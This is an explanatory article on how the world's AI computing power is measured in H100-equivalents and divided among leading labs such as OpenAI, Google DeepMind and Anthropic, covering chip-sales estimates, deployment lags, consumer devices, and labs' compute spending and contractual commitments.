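# How AI computing power is divided among the leading labs, and how much of the world's total one lab has

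## What compute is and what a share of it means

Compute, short for computing power, is the capacity of computer chips to carry out arithmetic. Training an AI model and running it for users both take a great deal of compute, and a few AI labs now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on it. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used 10 to 15 percent of the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025, probably more than any other lab. The five labs with the most compute probably used less than half between them. The estimates are by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI chips, data centers and models.

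OpenAI has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, a small share for the company that set off the boom in AI chips. The figure depends on what is counted. OpenAI's share is much larger if the total includes only the leading labs' compute, and much smaller if it includes every computer on earth. Counting only the chips a lab owns would also miss most of OpenAI's compute, because OpenAI rents it.

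### AI chips and why forecasters watch them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and both training and running it consist mostly of multiplying and adding. Many of these operations do not depend on one another, so AI chips specialize in doing thousands of them at once, which makes them far faster at this work than ordinary processors. The main families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (named for the graphics chips they descend from), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Engineers measure their speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and the largest AI projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

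Labs use this capacity for R&D, which includes running experiments and training models, and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

Forecasters treat compute as a main input to AI progress partly because the compute behind the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's count, and the models have improved along with it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* adds that labs need compute for the experiments that lead to further progress, as well as for big training runs. Compute is also useful to forecasters because outsiders can observe it. Chip makers report their revenue, and a data center under construction shows up in satellite images and permit filings well before anyone trains a model there. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very fast AI progress, therefore starts with the world's stock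 of AI compute, then divides it among the companies that own it and the companies that use it. It expects that stock to grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027.

Epoch AI notes that the five labs with the most compute are not necessarily the five with the best models.

### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them means little. Epoch AI therefore converts every fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

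H100e = number of chips × (one chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ an H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

"8-bit" means that the chip stores each number in eight binary digits. This is less precise than is usual in computing, but major labs now widely use it for training and inference. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 4,614 trillion for the seventh-generation TPU, about 2.3 times as many, so one million of these TPUs count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak of 1,299 trillion, about two-thirds of an H100's, so the roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips on Amazon's Indiana campus at the end of 2025 count as only about 470,000 H100e.

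Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the H100e as an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications. Its clearest omission is memory. Nvidia's H200 has more and faster memory than the H100, but it also counts as exactly one H100e because its arithmetic speed is the same. In August 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis found long-term rental prices of about $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $1.60 for an H200, nearly a quarter more. This omission matters more for inference, where memory often limits speed, than for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Agents also differ in how much of each they need. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes large differences in the ratio of arithmetic to memory between, say, a chatbot and a system that operates a computer.

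Networking also matters, because a large model runs across many chips at once and slow links between them waste the chips' speed. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a second index that includes memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that measure, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so tracking only H100e would miss a good part of that growth.

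Numerical precision can also mislead readers, mainly when they compare figures from different sources. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. The same TPU that does 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second does 2,307 trillion at 16 bits. The H100e is a peak rate, but real chips wait for data, break down and sit idle between jobs. A third of peak would be an ordinary result for a training run.

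Most of these errors would cancel out when calculating a lab's share if every lab had the same mix of chips as the rest of the world, but the mixes differ. OpenAI runs mostly on Nvidia chips, Google relies heavily on its own TPUs, and Trainium2 probably made up about half of Anthropic's fleet by electrical power at the end of 2025. Small differences in H100e are therefore weak evidence that one lab has more compute than another.

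### Capacity, work, spending and commitments

News reports on AI compute mix up four quantities.

Capacity is how much computing a lab could run at a given moment, so a capacity figure needs a date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. A figure for "2025" without a month could therefore be off by a factor of about four.

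Work is the total number of operations performed over a period. One million H100e running for a year at a third of peak would perform about 2 × 10²⁸ 8-bit operations. Training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶, making it one of the largest training runs with a public estimate. The year's work would be enough for about forty such runs, or about twenty with 16-bit arithmetic. A growing fleet does much less work in a year than its December capacity suggests. A lab that grows at a steady percentage rate from 250,000 to 1 million H100e over a year has an average capacity of (1,000,000 − 250,000) ÷ ln 4, or about 540,000, so it does little more than half the work that its year-end fleet could do in twelve months.

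Spending is what the lab pays in a year. It differs from capacity partly because of timing, and annualized figures add to the difference. From July through September 2026, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure, which Epoch AI annualizes to nearly $40 billion. But the first quarter's compute bill was reportedly only about $3 billion, so Anthropic had not yet spent close to $40 billion in any twelve months. Prices also differ. Nvidia earns a high margin on its chips, and Epoch AI finds that some custom chips deliver more performance per dollar. A lab with a tenth of the world's spending could therefore have noticeably more or less than a tenth of its capacity.

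Commitments are contracts to pay for capacity in later years, and they get the biggest headlines. In 2025 Meta signed a $14.2 billion deal with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. The deal runs to the end of 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. Very little of it, possibly none, was active at the end of 2025. Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that even in early 2026 Meta was paying at most $800 million a year. Counting the full $14.2 billion as compute Meta had in 2025 would greatly overstate how much it had.

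### Owning, renting and using

Five labs probably had the most compute in 2025 and 2026:

- OpenAI rents nearly all of its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.
- Google DeepMind is the AI lab inside Google and develops the Gemini models, mostly on Google's own chips.
- Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025 and has since added other suppliers.
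- Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's AI division, and it shares Meta's chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for users.
- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok models and is part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which owns most of the data centers the lab uses.

The list could be missing a lab. Epoch AI says it began with American labs because it knows that industry best, and it does not know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon give their in-house labs.

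The hyperscalers, the largest American data center owners, hold most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three biggest cloud businesses, renting capacity to outside customers while keeping some for themselves. Oracle uses its AI chips mainly for cloud customers. Meta has no cloud division and buys chips for its own products.

Google and Meta thus appear twice, as hyperscalers and as the parent companies of labs, and this overlap is the most common source of counting errors. A Google data center may hold some TPUs that DeepMind uses, some that Anthropic rents, and some that rank search results or ads, all owned by Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, while its *AI Chip Users* (2026) assigns them to the lab that rents them. Both methods are reasonable, but adding a figure from one to a figure from the other counts some chips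 twice.

A single deal can also change which lab uses a data center without changing who owns it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e that xAI had built for itself. The deal moved that compute from xAI's share to Anthropic's if shares are counted by use.

It is also debatable whether a lab has "used" the compute when a cloud company sells access to the lab's models on its own platform, as happens with OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI counts this compute as the lab's only if the lab pays for it. It includes the chips behind these services in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them, but leaves the ones Microsoft ran out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI did not pay for them. This choice could shift either lab's figure by 10 to 25 percent.

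### From capacity to a share

The formula is simple:

share = lab's capacity ÷ world capacity

Both numbers have to be in the same unit and for the same date. What matters most after that is the denominator. Take an invented lab that uses 1 million H100e, and some equally invented totals:

| Denominator | Total (H100e) | The lab's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by the leading labs | 4 million | 25% |
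| AI chips running in data centers | 8 million | 12.5% |
| All AI chips sold so far | 10 million | 10% |
| All computers, including phones and game consoles | 100 million | 1% |

The lab is the same in every row. The two middle rows differ because a chip can take weeks or months to go from sale to first use, and for real labs that delay alone changes the share by several percentage points. Estimates of "world AI compute" normally use one of these two totals.

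The bottom row, "all the world's computing power," has no single value unless we specify the precision of the arithmetic, and neither does a lab's share of it. Builders of traditional supercomputers rate them on 64-bit arithmetic, which is much more demanding than 8-bit arithmetic. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* points out that a machine with 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations a second) at 64 bits is more powerful than one with 100 petaflops at 8 bits.

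A lab's share of capacity can also differ slightly from its share of the work done. Suppose the invented lab quadrupled its chips over the year while the world's running chips tripled to 8 million. The lab would end the year with 12.5 percent of capacity but would have done only about 11 percent of the year's work, assuming everyone keeps their chips equally busy.

Estimates of a lab's share are uncertain because labs rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI works from indirect evidence, such as electrical power and cloud bills, and gives each uncertain input a range. A program draws a value from every range, computes the lab's capacity, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the headline estimate. The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results, and Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that it contains the true value. For DeepMind at the end of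 2025, the interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e. The input ranges are based on judgment as well as data. For example, Epoch AI calls its range for how Meta splits its chips "vibe-sy".

A lab's share is one uncertain number divided by another, so its interval depends on how the errors in the two numbers are related. Say the invented lab's interval is 0.8 to 1.25 million H100e and the interval for all chips sold is 8 to 12.5 million. Pairing the lowest with the highest gives shares from 6.4 to 15.6 percent, but that requires two unlikely errors in opposite directions. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal (symmetric in percentage terms), the 90% interval is narrower, about 7.3 to 13.7 percent. Often the errors are not independent. The DeepMind estimate starts from an estimate of all Google's chips, which is also part of the world total, so an error in Google's count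 moves both numbers in the same direction and partly cancels. Shared errors also mean that two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is implausible that the smaller one is ahead.

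## Counting the world's compute

Most companies that design AI chips do not disclose how many they sell. But listed companies report their revenue every quarter, and analysts and reporters publish estimates of what each chip costs. Epoch AI therefore estimates the world's AI compute mainly by dividing each designer's revenue by the price of its chips. It fills the gaps with company statements and other analysts' figures. Its *Methodology* lists the assumptions for each designer.

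### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sells about two-thirds of the world's AI compute. In an early version of the count, covering 2022 to mid-2024, Epoch AI started from Nvidia's data center revenue of $111 billion over that period. About 80 to 85 percent of that, or around $90 billion, came from AI chips, and the rest came from networking equipment. The A100, the flagship chip of 2022, cost $10,000 to $15,000, and the H100 that followed cost $20,000 to $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia had sold the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s.

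The current version works through each quarter and each chip model:

1. Start with the revenue that Nvidia reports as "compute", which excludes networking. This was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. Subtract 1 to 5 percent for software and cloud services.
2. Split the revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. Blackwell chips, for example, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of data center sales. One quarter later they made up nearly 70 percent of compute revenue.
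3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price. Epoch AI uses $25,000 to $32,000 for a Hopper chip (an H100 or H200) in 2024, $33,000 to $42,000 for a Blackwell chip in a GB200 system, and $10,000 to $15,000 for the H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia made for China.
4. Multiply the number of chips by each model's H100e. A GB200 chip counts as about 2.5.

Uncertain prices make chip counts based on revenue less reliable, partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so the revenue includes other parts. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue outside China at about $126 billion through October 2025. That implies about 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000.

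In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported shipments of 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. (His slide listed 6 million Blackwells because he counts the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If all the Blackwells missing from the model were GB200s, its total is short by about 0.9 million H100e, or about 5 percent of all the AI compute sold by then. That is close for an estimate based on revenue, but the Hopper match is weaker evidence because Epoch AI raised the Hopper prices in its model partly to fit Huang's figure.

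Estimating Google's compute takes more steps. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, a chip company that handles their physical design and orders them from the factory. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking was about $20 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. Custom AI processors made up about 65 percent of that, or $13 billion, of which Google probably paid around $12 billion. TPUs have no list price, so Epoch AI estimates one by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging, then applying Broadcom's profit margin. A seventh-generation TPU costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make. At a gross margin of 60 percent, the price would be 5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $12,500, close to the median estimate of $12,000 from Epoch's model.

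The last step, dividing Google's spending among TPU generations, has a large effect on the estimate of its computing power. Epoch AI revised its assumptions in January 2026 after talking to experts. The main change was to assume that Google switches to new generations faster. The revisions raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5 percent, but their estimated computing power by 36 percent (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026).

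Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on satellite images and company statements about two large campuses, plus a guess at the share of Amazon's fleet they held. In February 2026, Amazon announced that it had "landed" 1.4 million. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e from the world total. Estimates of fleets whose owners disclose nothing could also be far off.

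AMD reports sales of AI chips and ordinary server processors together, so Epoch AI has to estimate the split, mainly from AMD's statement that AI chips earned more than $5 billion in 2024. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on other analysts, whose estimates differ widely. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. Epoch AI uses the higher number, partly because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail, and converts it to 530,000 H100e. It has since added Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer whose 2025 sales total only about 29,000 H100e.

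Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives sales for the last quarter of 2025 in the same unit:

| Designer | Main evidence for the count | Sales, Q4 2025 (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported compute revenue, prices | 2.96 million | 66% |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue, production costs | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | Partial revenue disclosures, prices | 226,000 | 5% |
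| Amazon | Amazon's own chip count | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | Other analysts' estimates | 132,000 | 3% |

The total is more reliable because the best evidence is for the largest seller. Even a 50 percent error in Huawei's number would change the quarter's total by less than 2 percent. For individual chips, Epoch AI's 90% intervals mostly extend from the median by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

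### The totals so far

Epoch AI first published the count on 8 January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The chips alone, without the rest of the server or the cooling, could draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption.

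The later and more often cited total is about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Most of the difference from the earlier total probably comes from one more quarter of sales. The five designers in the table sold about 4.5 million H100e between October and December, so the total at the end of September was close to 16 million.

More than half of the 20 million dates from 2025, when the world's stock roughly tripled. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, quarterly sales of new compute grew roughly sixfold a year. Epoch AI finds that growth has slowed to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which still doubles quarterly sales every nine months.

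The growth rates in Epoch AI's late-2026 updates imply a total of around 40 million H100e at the end of September 2026, though they don't support a more precise figure. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year from 4.5 million H100e, the designers sold about 22 million more in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to around 42 million. Applying Epoch AI's estimate that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year to the 16 million of September 2025 also gives about 42 million. Both calculations use the same sales data, so their agreement shows only that the arithmetic is consistent.

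Individual chip designers can differ a lot from the smooth curve. Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, by the end of July.

### Chips sold and chips running

A chip enters the count when its designer books the sale. At that point it may be on its way to a company that builds servers, or in a crate next to an unfinished data center. The stock grows so fast that even a short delay removes a large part of it:

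| Assumed deployment lag | AI compute running at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | about 20 million H100e |
| One quarter | about 16 million |
| Two quarters | about 12 million |

The method is to look up how much the designers had sold one or two quarters earlier. A lab's share is a third larger if the total is 12 million rather than 16 million, so the choice of lag matters more than most of the details about prices.

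There is little direct evidence on the lag. CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware started earning money about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". CoreWeave's business is getting AI chips running quickly, so it may be faster than average. It also measures from when the servers arrive, whereas Nvidia may book the sale earlier, when it ships chips to the company that assembles those servers. Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters in its estimates for individual labs, with a median of one quarter. That seems reasonable, and it makes 16 million the better single figure for the end of 2025, but 12 million is hard to rule out.

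The lag also changes over time. In early 2025, overheating server racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months, even after cloud companies had received the equipment. An unusually small share of the chips sold was running in the first half of that year. Epoch AI knows of no comparable problem with the GB300, the next version.

Shortages of power or building space could have the same effect, but if they lasted, chip sales would probably fall. A company may buy chips it cannot yet install to secure its supply, but it cannot keep doing so for years. Strong sales in later quarters are therefore some evidence that earlier chips were installed.

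Using one lag for every chip causes a subtler error. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips spend a year in storage and the rest start running almost immediately. With the growth of 2025, from about 6.7 million H100e sold to 20 million, a uniform one-year lag would put the running stock at 6.7 million. The true figure would be a third of 20 million plus two-thirds of 6.7 million, or about 11 million. A uniform lag equal to the average wait of eight months would still give only 9.6 million. When sales grow exponentially, a uniform lag at the average wait always gives too low a figure, because the chips that start quickly come disproportionately from the latest and largest batches. Real waits surely vary less than in this example, so the underestimate is smaller.

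Applying a quarter's lag to Amazon's chips may add a small error by excluding some that were already running. Amazon said the chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already working, but it also called them "fully subscribed", which suggests that customers were using them.

### What the count leaves out

Several companies make AI chips that are not in the total. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft has said little about how many Maia chips it has. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. It wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025, so it probably fell short. The startups Cerebras and Groq also sell AI chips, and Groq told investors to expect $500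 million of revenue in 2025.

Epoch AI thinks the missing designers together account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI compute. It bases this on supplies of memory and packaging and on company research, some of which it calls shallow. If the full 10 percent were missing, the total would rise from 20 million to about 22 million, and a lab's share would fall by a tenth, for example from 10 percent to 9 percent.

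Smuggling has little effect on the world total, because Nvidia's sales figures include its chips wherever they end up. It has a larger effect on China's total, of which smuggled chips may make up a third. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. Resale can also cause a chip to be counted under the wrong owner, but it doesn't change the world total.

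Epoch AI's count includes chips that have broken down or been retired, which makes the total too high. It also leaves out Nvidia's sales before 2022, Google's before 2023 and other designers' before 2024, which makes the total too low. Both errors are small because the stock has grown so fast, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a 2025 total of 20 million H100e implies fewer than 600,000 at the end of 2022. Losing all of those chips would lower the 2025 total by only 3 percent. Retirements will matter more if growth slows, because old chips will then make up a larger share of the stock.

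### All the world's computers

The count so far includes only chips built for AI in data centers. Most of the world's computers are phones, laptops, game consoles and ordinary servers, and these can also multiply and add.

The classic estimate of the world's computing capacity is from Martin Hilbert and Priscila López's *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011). They estimated that all general-purpose computers together could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007, and that this capacity had grown by 58 percent a year since 1986. About 3,200 H100s at their peak 8-bit speed would perform that many operations per second, although an 8-bit operation is not equivalent to an instruction.

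A rough figure for the end of 2025 can come from shipments, the years a device stays in use, and a typical peak speed. All the inputs in this table are round assumptions, not measurements:

| Device | Shipped per year × years in use | Peak 8-bit operations per second, each | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 1.25 billion × 4 | 5 trillion | 13 million |
| PCs, without gaming GPUs | 250 million × 6 | 5 trillion | 4 million |
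| Gaming GPUs | 50 million × 5 | 100 trillion | 13 million |
| Game consoles | 40 million × 5 | 20 trillion | 2 million |
| Ordinary servers | 14 million × 5 | 20 trillion | 1 million |

Excluding AI chips, the sum is a little over 30 million H100e. Adding the 20 million H100e of AI chips sold brings the total for all computers to about 50 million. AI chips would make up roughly two-fifths of that total, and OpenAI, with about 1.7 million H100e by Epoch AI's estimate, would have around 3 percent.

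The device counts are probably right to within about a third, but the speed estimates are much less certain. A recent high-end phone has a dedicated AI circuit that can do more than 30 trillion 8-bit operations per second, while an old or low-end phone may do less than 1 trillion. The average could easily be as low as 2 trillion or as high as 15 trillion, and that range alone moves the phones' total from 5 million to 38 million H100e. All the ordinary devices together might total 10 million to 100 million H100e, and OpenAI's share of all computing might be anywhere from 1 to 6 percent.

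The answer also depends on the precision used. AI chips owe much of their lead to low-precision arithmetic, and an H100 does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at only about a thirtieth of its 8-bit speed. Phones and gaming GPUs slow down much less. At 32 bits, a phone or PC might do 1 trillion operations per second and a gaming GPU 10 trillion. The world's ordinary devices would then total around 10²² operations per second, and its AI chips little more than 10²¹. OpenAI would have at most about 1 percent of the combined total.

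Hilbert and López's growth rate offers a crude check on these totals. Another 18 years of growth at 58 percent a year would bring their 2007 figure to about 2.4 × 10²² instructions per second. This falls between the 32-bit and 8-bit totals for ordinary devices, the second of which is about 6 × 10²². An 18-year extrapolation is unreliable, but this one makes a hundredfold error in the totals less likely.

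Epoch AI considers consumer devices insignificant for AI, citing chip revenue. Nvidia's data center division alone took in about $200 billion in 2025, a quarter of the roughly $800 billion the world spent on chips of every kind. Nearly 90 percent of Nvidia's revenue now comes from data centers, which leaves little for gaming. One year's revenue is a poor guide to raw capacity, because people keep using phones and PCs they bought years ago. Going by the table above, those devices still appear to have more peak arithmetic than the AI chips do. But Epoch AI is right that they are less useful for AI. A phone can run a small model for its owner, but billions of phones on batteries and home internet connections could not train a large one at anything near the speed their combined arithmetic would imply.

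## What the labs spend on compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so their bills give a fairly direct view of what a leading lab pays for it:

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | about $50 billion (planned) | about $18.5 billion (January to September) |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are cloud bills from press reports. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on the technology news site The Information and allows for an error of about 20 percent either way. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, published by Where's Your Ed At, can be used to partly check the Anthropic figure. It cites sources who put Anthropic's payments to Amazon at $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025. If Anthropic's spending grew steadily, that would be about 65 percent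 of the year's Amazon bill, which would total around $4 billion. The rest of Epoch AI's estimate, a little under $3 billion, would then have gone to Google and smaller suppliers, which seems plausible.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 figures are better because the company published them itself. In October it submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. A week later, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the third quarter. The compute bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and $9.9 billion in the third (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). The remaining $3 billion or so is the reported figure for the first quarter.

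OpenAI has committed to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, about three times what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI's Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic's spending has grown roughly fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI in 2025. If Anthropic spends at least as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its total for the year will be at least $28 billion, or 57 percent of OpenAI's planned spending.

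The two columns don't cover quite the same things, because only Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models on cloud companies' platforms. Anthropic's 2026 figures are also for "compute and infrastructure", which may include more than the cloud bills of earlier years, so part of the jump could come from a wider definition.

### Labs that use a parent company's chips

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI have no comparable bills, because their parent companies supply most of their compute. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities". That line also includes head-office costs and some legal settlements, so DeepMind's compute costs can't be separated out. Meta reports capital spending only for the whole company.

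SpaceX also rents out chips, which further complicates its spending figures. According to InterCapital, SpaceX's May 2026 S-1 disclosed a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the Colossus data centers. Part of SpaceX's chip spending therefore goes to serving a rival of its own lab.

The rent a lab would pay for the same capacity is a rough substitute for a compute bill. DeepMind probably had between 1.0 million and 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. At $1.30 an hour, the price of a long-term H100 rental in August 2025, that would cost $11 billion to $28 billion a year. OpenAI's 2025 bill falls inside that range. Google's actual cost was probably well below the rental value, since it doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin and gets its own chips cheaply.

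### Research, inference and other costs

Company accounts separate the cost of serving paying customers from the cost of R&D. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Its compute bill for those six months was about $8.6 billion. Serving paying customers therefore accounted for at most 28 percent of the compute bill, and less if the $2.4 billion included other expenses. Most of the rest probably went to R&D, but some may have gone to free users and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

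Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for R&D in the same period. That figure is more likely Anthropic's entire R&D expense, including researchers' pay, than compute alone. If it were all compute, the two parts would add up to $12.1 billion, about $3.5 billion more than the whole compute bill. Staff costs across the company were $1.9 billion in the second quarter, so two quarters of pay could explain most of the gap.

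Inference seems to have taken a larger share of Anthropic's compute bill in 2025. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose 135 percent in a year, which puts it at about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. If the compute bill grew steadily, it was around $2.6 billion for that half, and serving customers took about 40 percent of it. Epoch AI's full-year figures are consistent with this. It estimates that Claude services on other companies' platforms brought in 20 to 25 percent of Anthropic's inference revenue and used roughly 10 percent of its compute. If inference revenue was proportional to the compute used, all inference took 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's compute.

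The apparent fall is surprising because Anthropic's revenue rose about fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic must have earned far more per dollar of inference, which let R&D spending grow even faster than the cost of serving customers. The exact percentages are less certain because the totals come from press reports and the split depends on which costs Anthropic assigns to customers.

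Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on compute for R&D and $2 billion on inference in 2024. R&D also accounted for the majority here, but the estimate is dated because OpenAI's compute bill has since grown about sevenfold.

Compute is the largest cost for smaller labs too. Epoch AI compares Anthropic with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose accounts are detailed enough to separate compute from staff costs. Compute made up 57 to 70 percent of total spending at all three companies, according to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that summarizes the comparison. Z.ai spent 58 percent of its budget on R&D compute alone. The figures cover all of 2025 for Anthropic, but only the first nine months for MiniMax and the first six for Z.ai.

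The two Chinese companies are much smaller than the American leaders. Anthropic's costs would far exceed those of either one, even after adjusting for the shorter periods. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

Compute made up $6.8 billion of Anthropic's $9.7 billion in costs, or 70 percent, the top of the 57 to 70 percent range. The $9.7 billion appears to be Anthropic's expected 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion plus an expected loss of $5.2 billion. That loss excludes depreciation and some other costs, so compute's true share was probably somewhat below 70 percent.

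Compute's share of costs is lower in the 2026 accounts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $10.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.5 billion in the third. Compute made up 53 percent of costs in the second quarter and 57 percent in the third. The third-quarter share would have been 64 percent without a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Staff cost $1.7 billion that quarter, so Anthropic spent almost six times as much on compute as on staff.

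Press reports often give compute spending as a share of revenue instead of costs. Anthropic spent 58 percent of its revenue on compute in the third quarter, which was close to compute's share of its costs only because the company nearly broke even. OpenAI expected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026, so its planned compute spending would be around 140 percent of revenue.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

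Anthropic's commitments are far larger than its bills, and the published totals range from about $390 billion to $901 billion. They measure different things:

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $389.9 billion | Cloud contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX |
| $475 billion | Cloud purchases from all major partners |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028 to 2031 |
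| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips |
| $895.4 billion | All purchases and leases, in the November 2 amendment |
| $900.9 billion | All purchases and leases, in the November 10 amendment |

The first four totals come from articles about the October version of the filing. Anthropic left the overall total blank in that version (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so reporters had to add up items from different parts of a 318-page document, and they chose different ones. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) arrived at roughly $800 billion from the same filing.

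Some of the differences can be explained. The $389.9 billion equals the sum of $114.5 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and $120.5 billion for SpaceX. Kahn calls the total a minimum, but Forlini describes the SpaceX part as "up to" $120.5 billion.

The SpaceX contract also shows how little of a headline commitment may be binding. InterCapital values the original agreement at up to $45 billion through May 2029, but either side could end it with 90 days' notice. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic was therefore committed to paying less than $4 billion at any time. It is unclear whether the later SpaceX deals have the same exit clause. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) counts only the Google, Amazon and Microsoft commitments as owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. By then the Google commitment had risen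 to $121.3 billion, bringing the total for the three to $276.2 billion.

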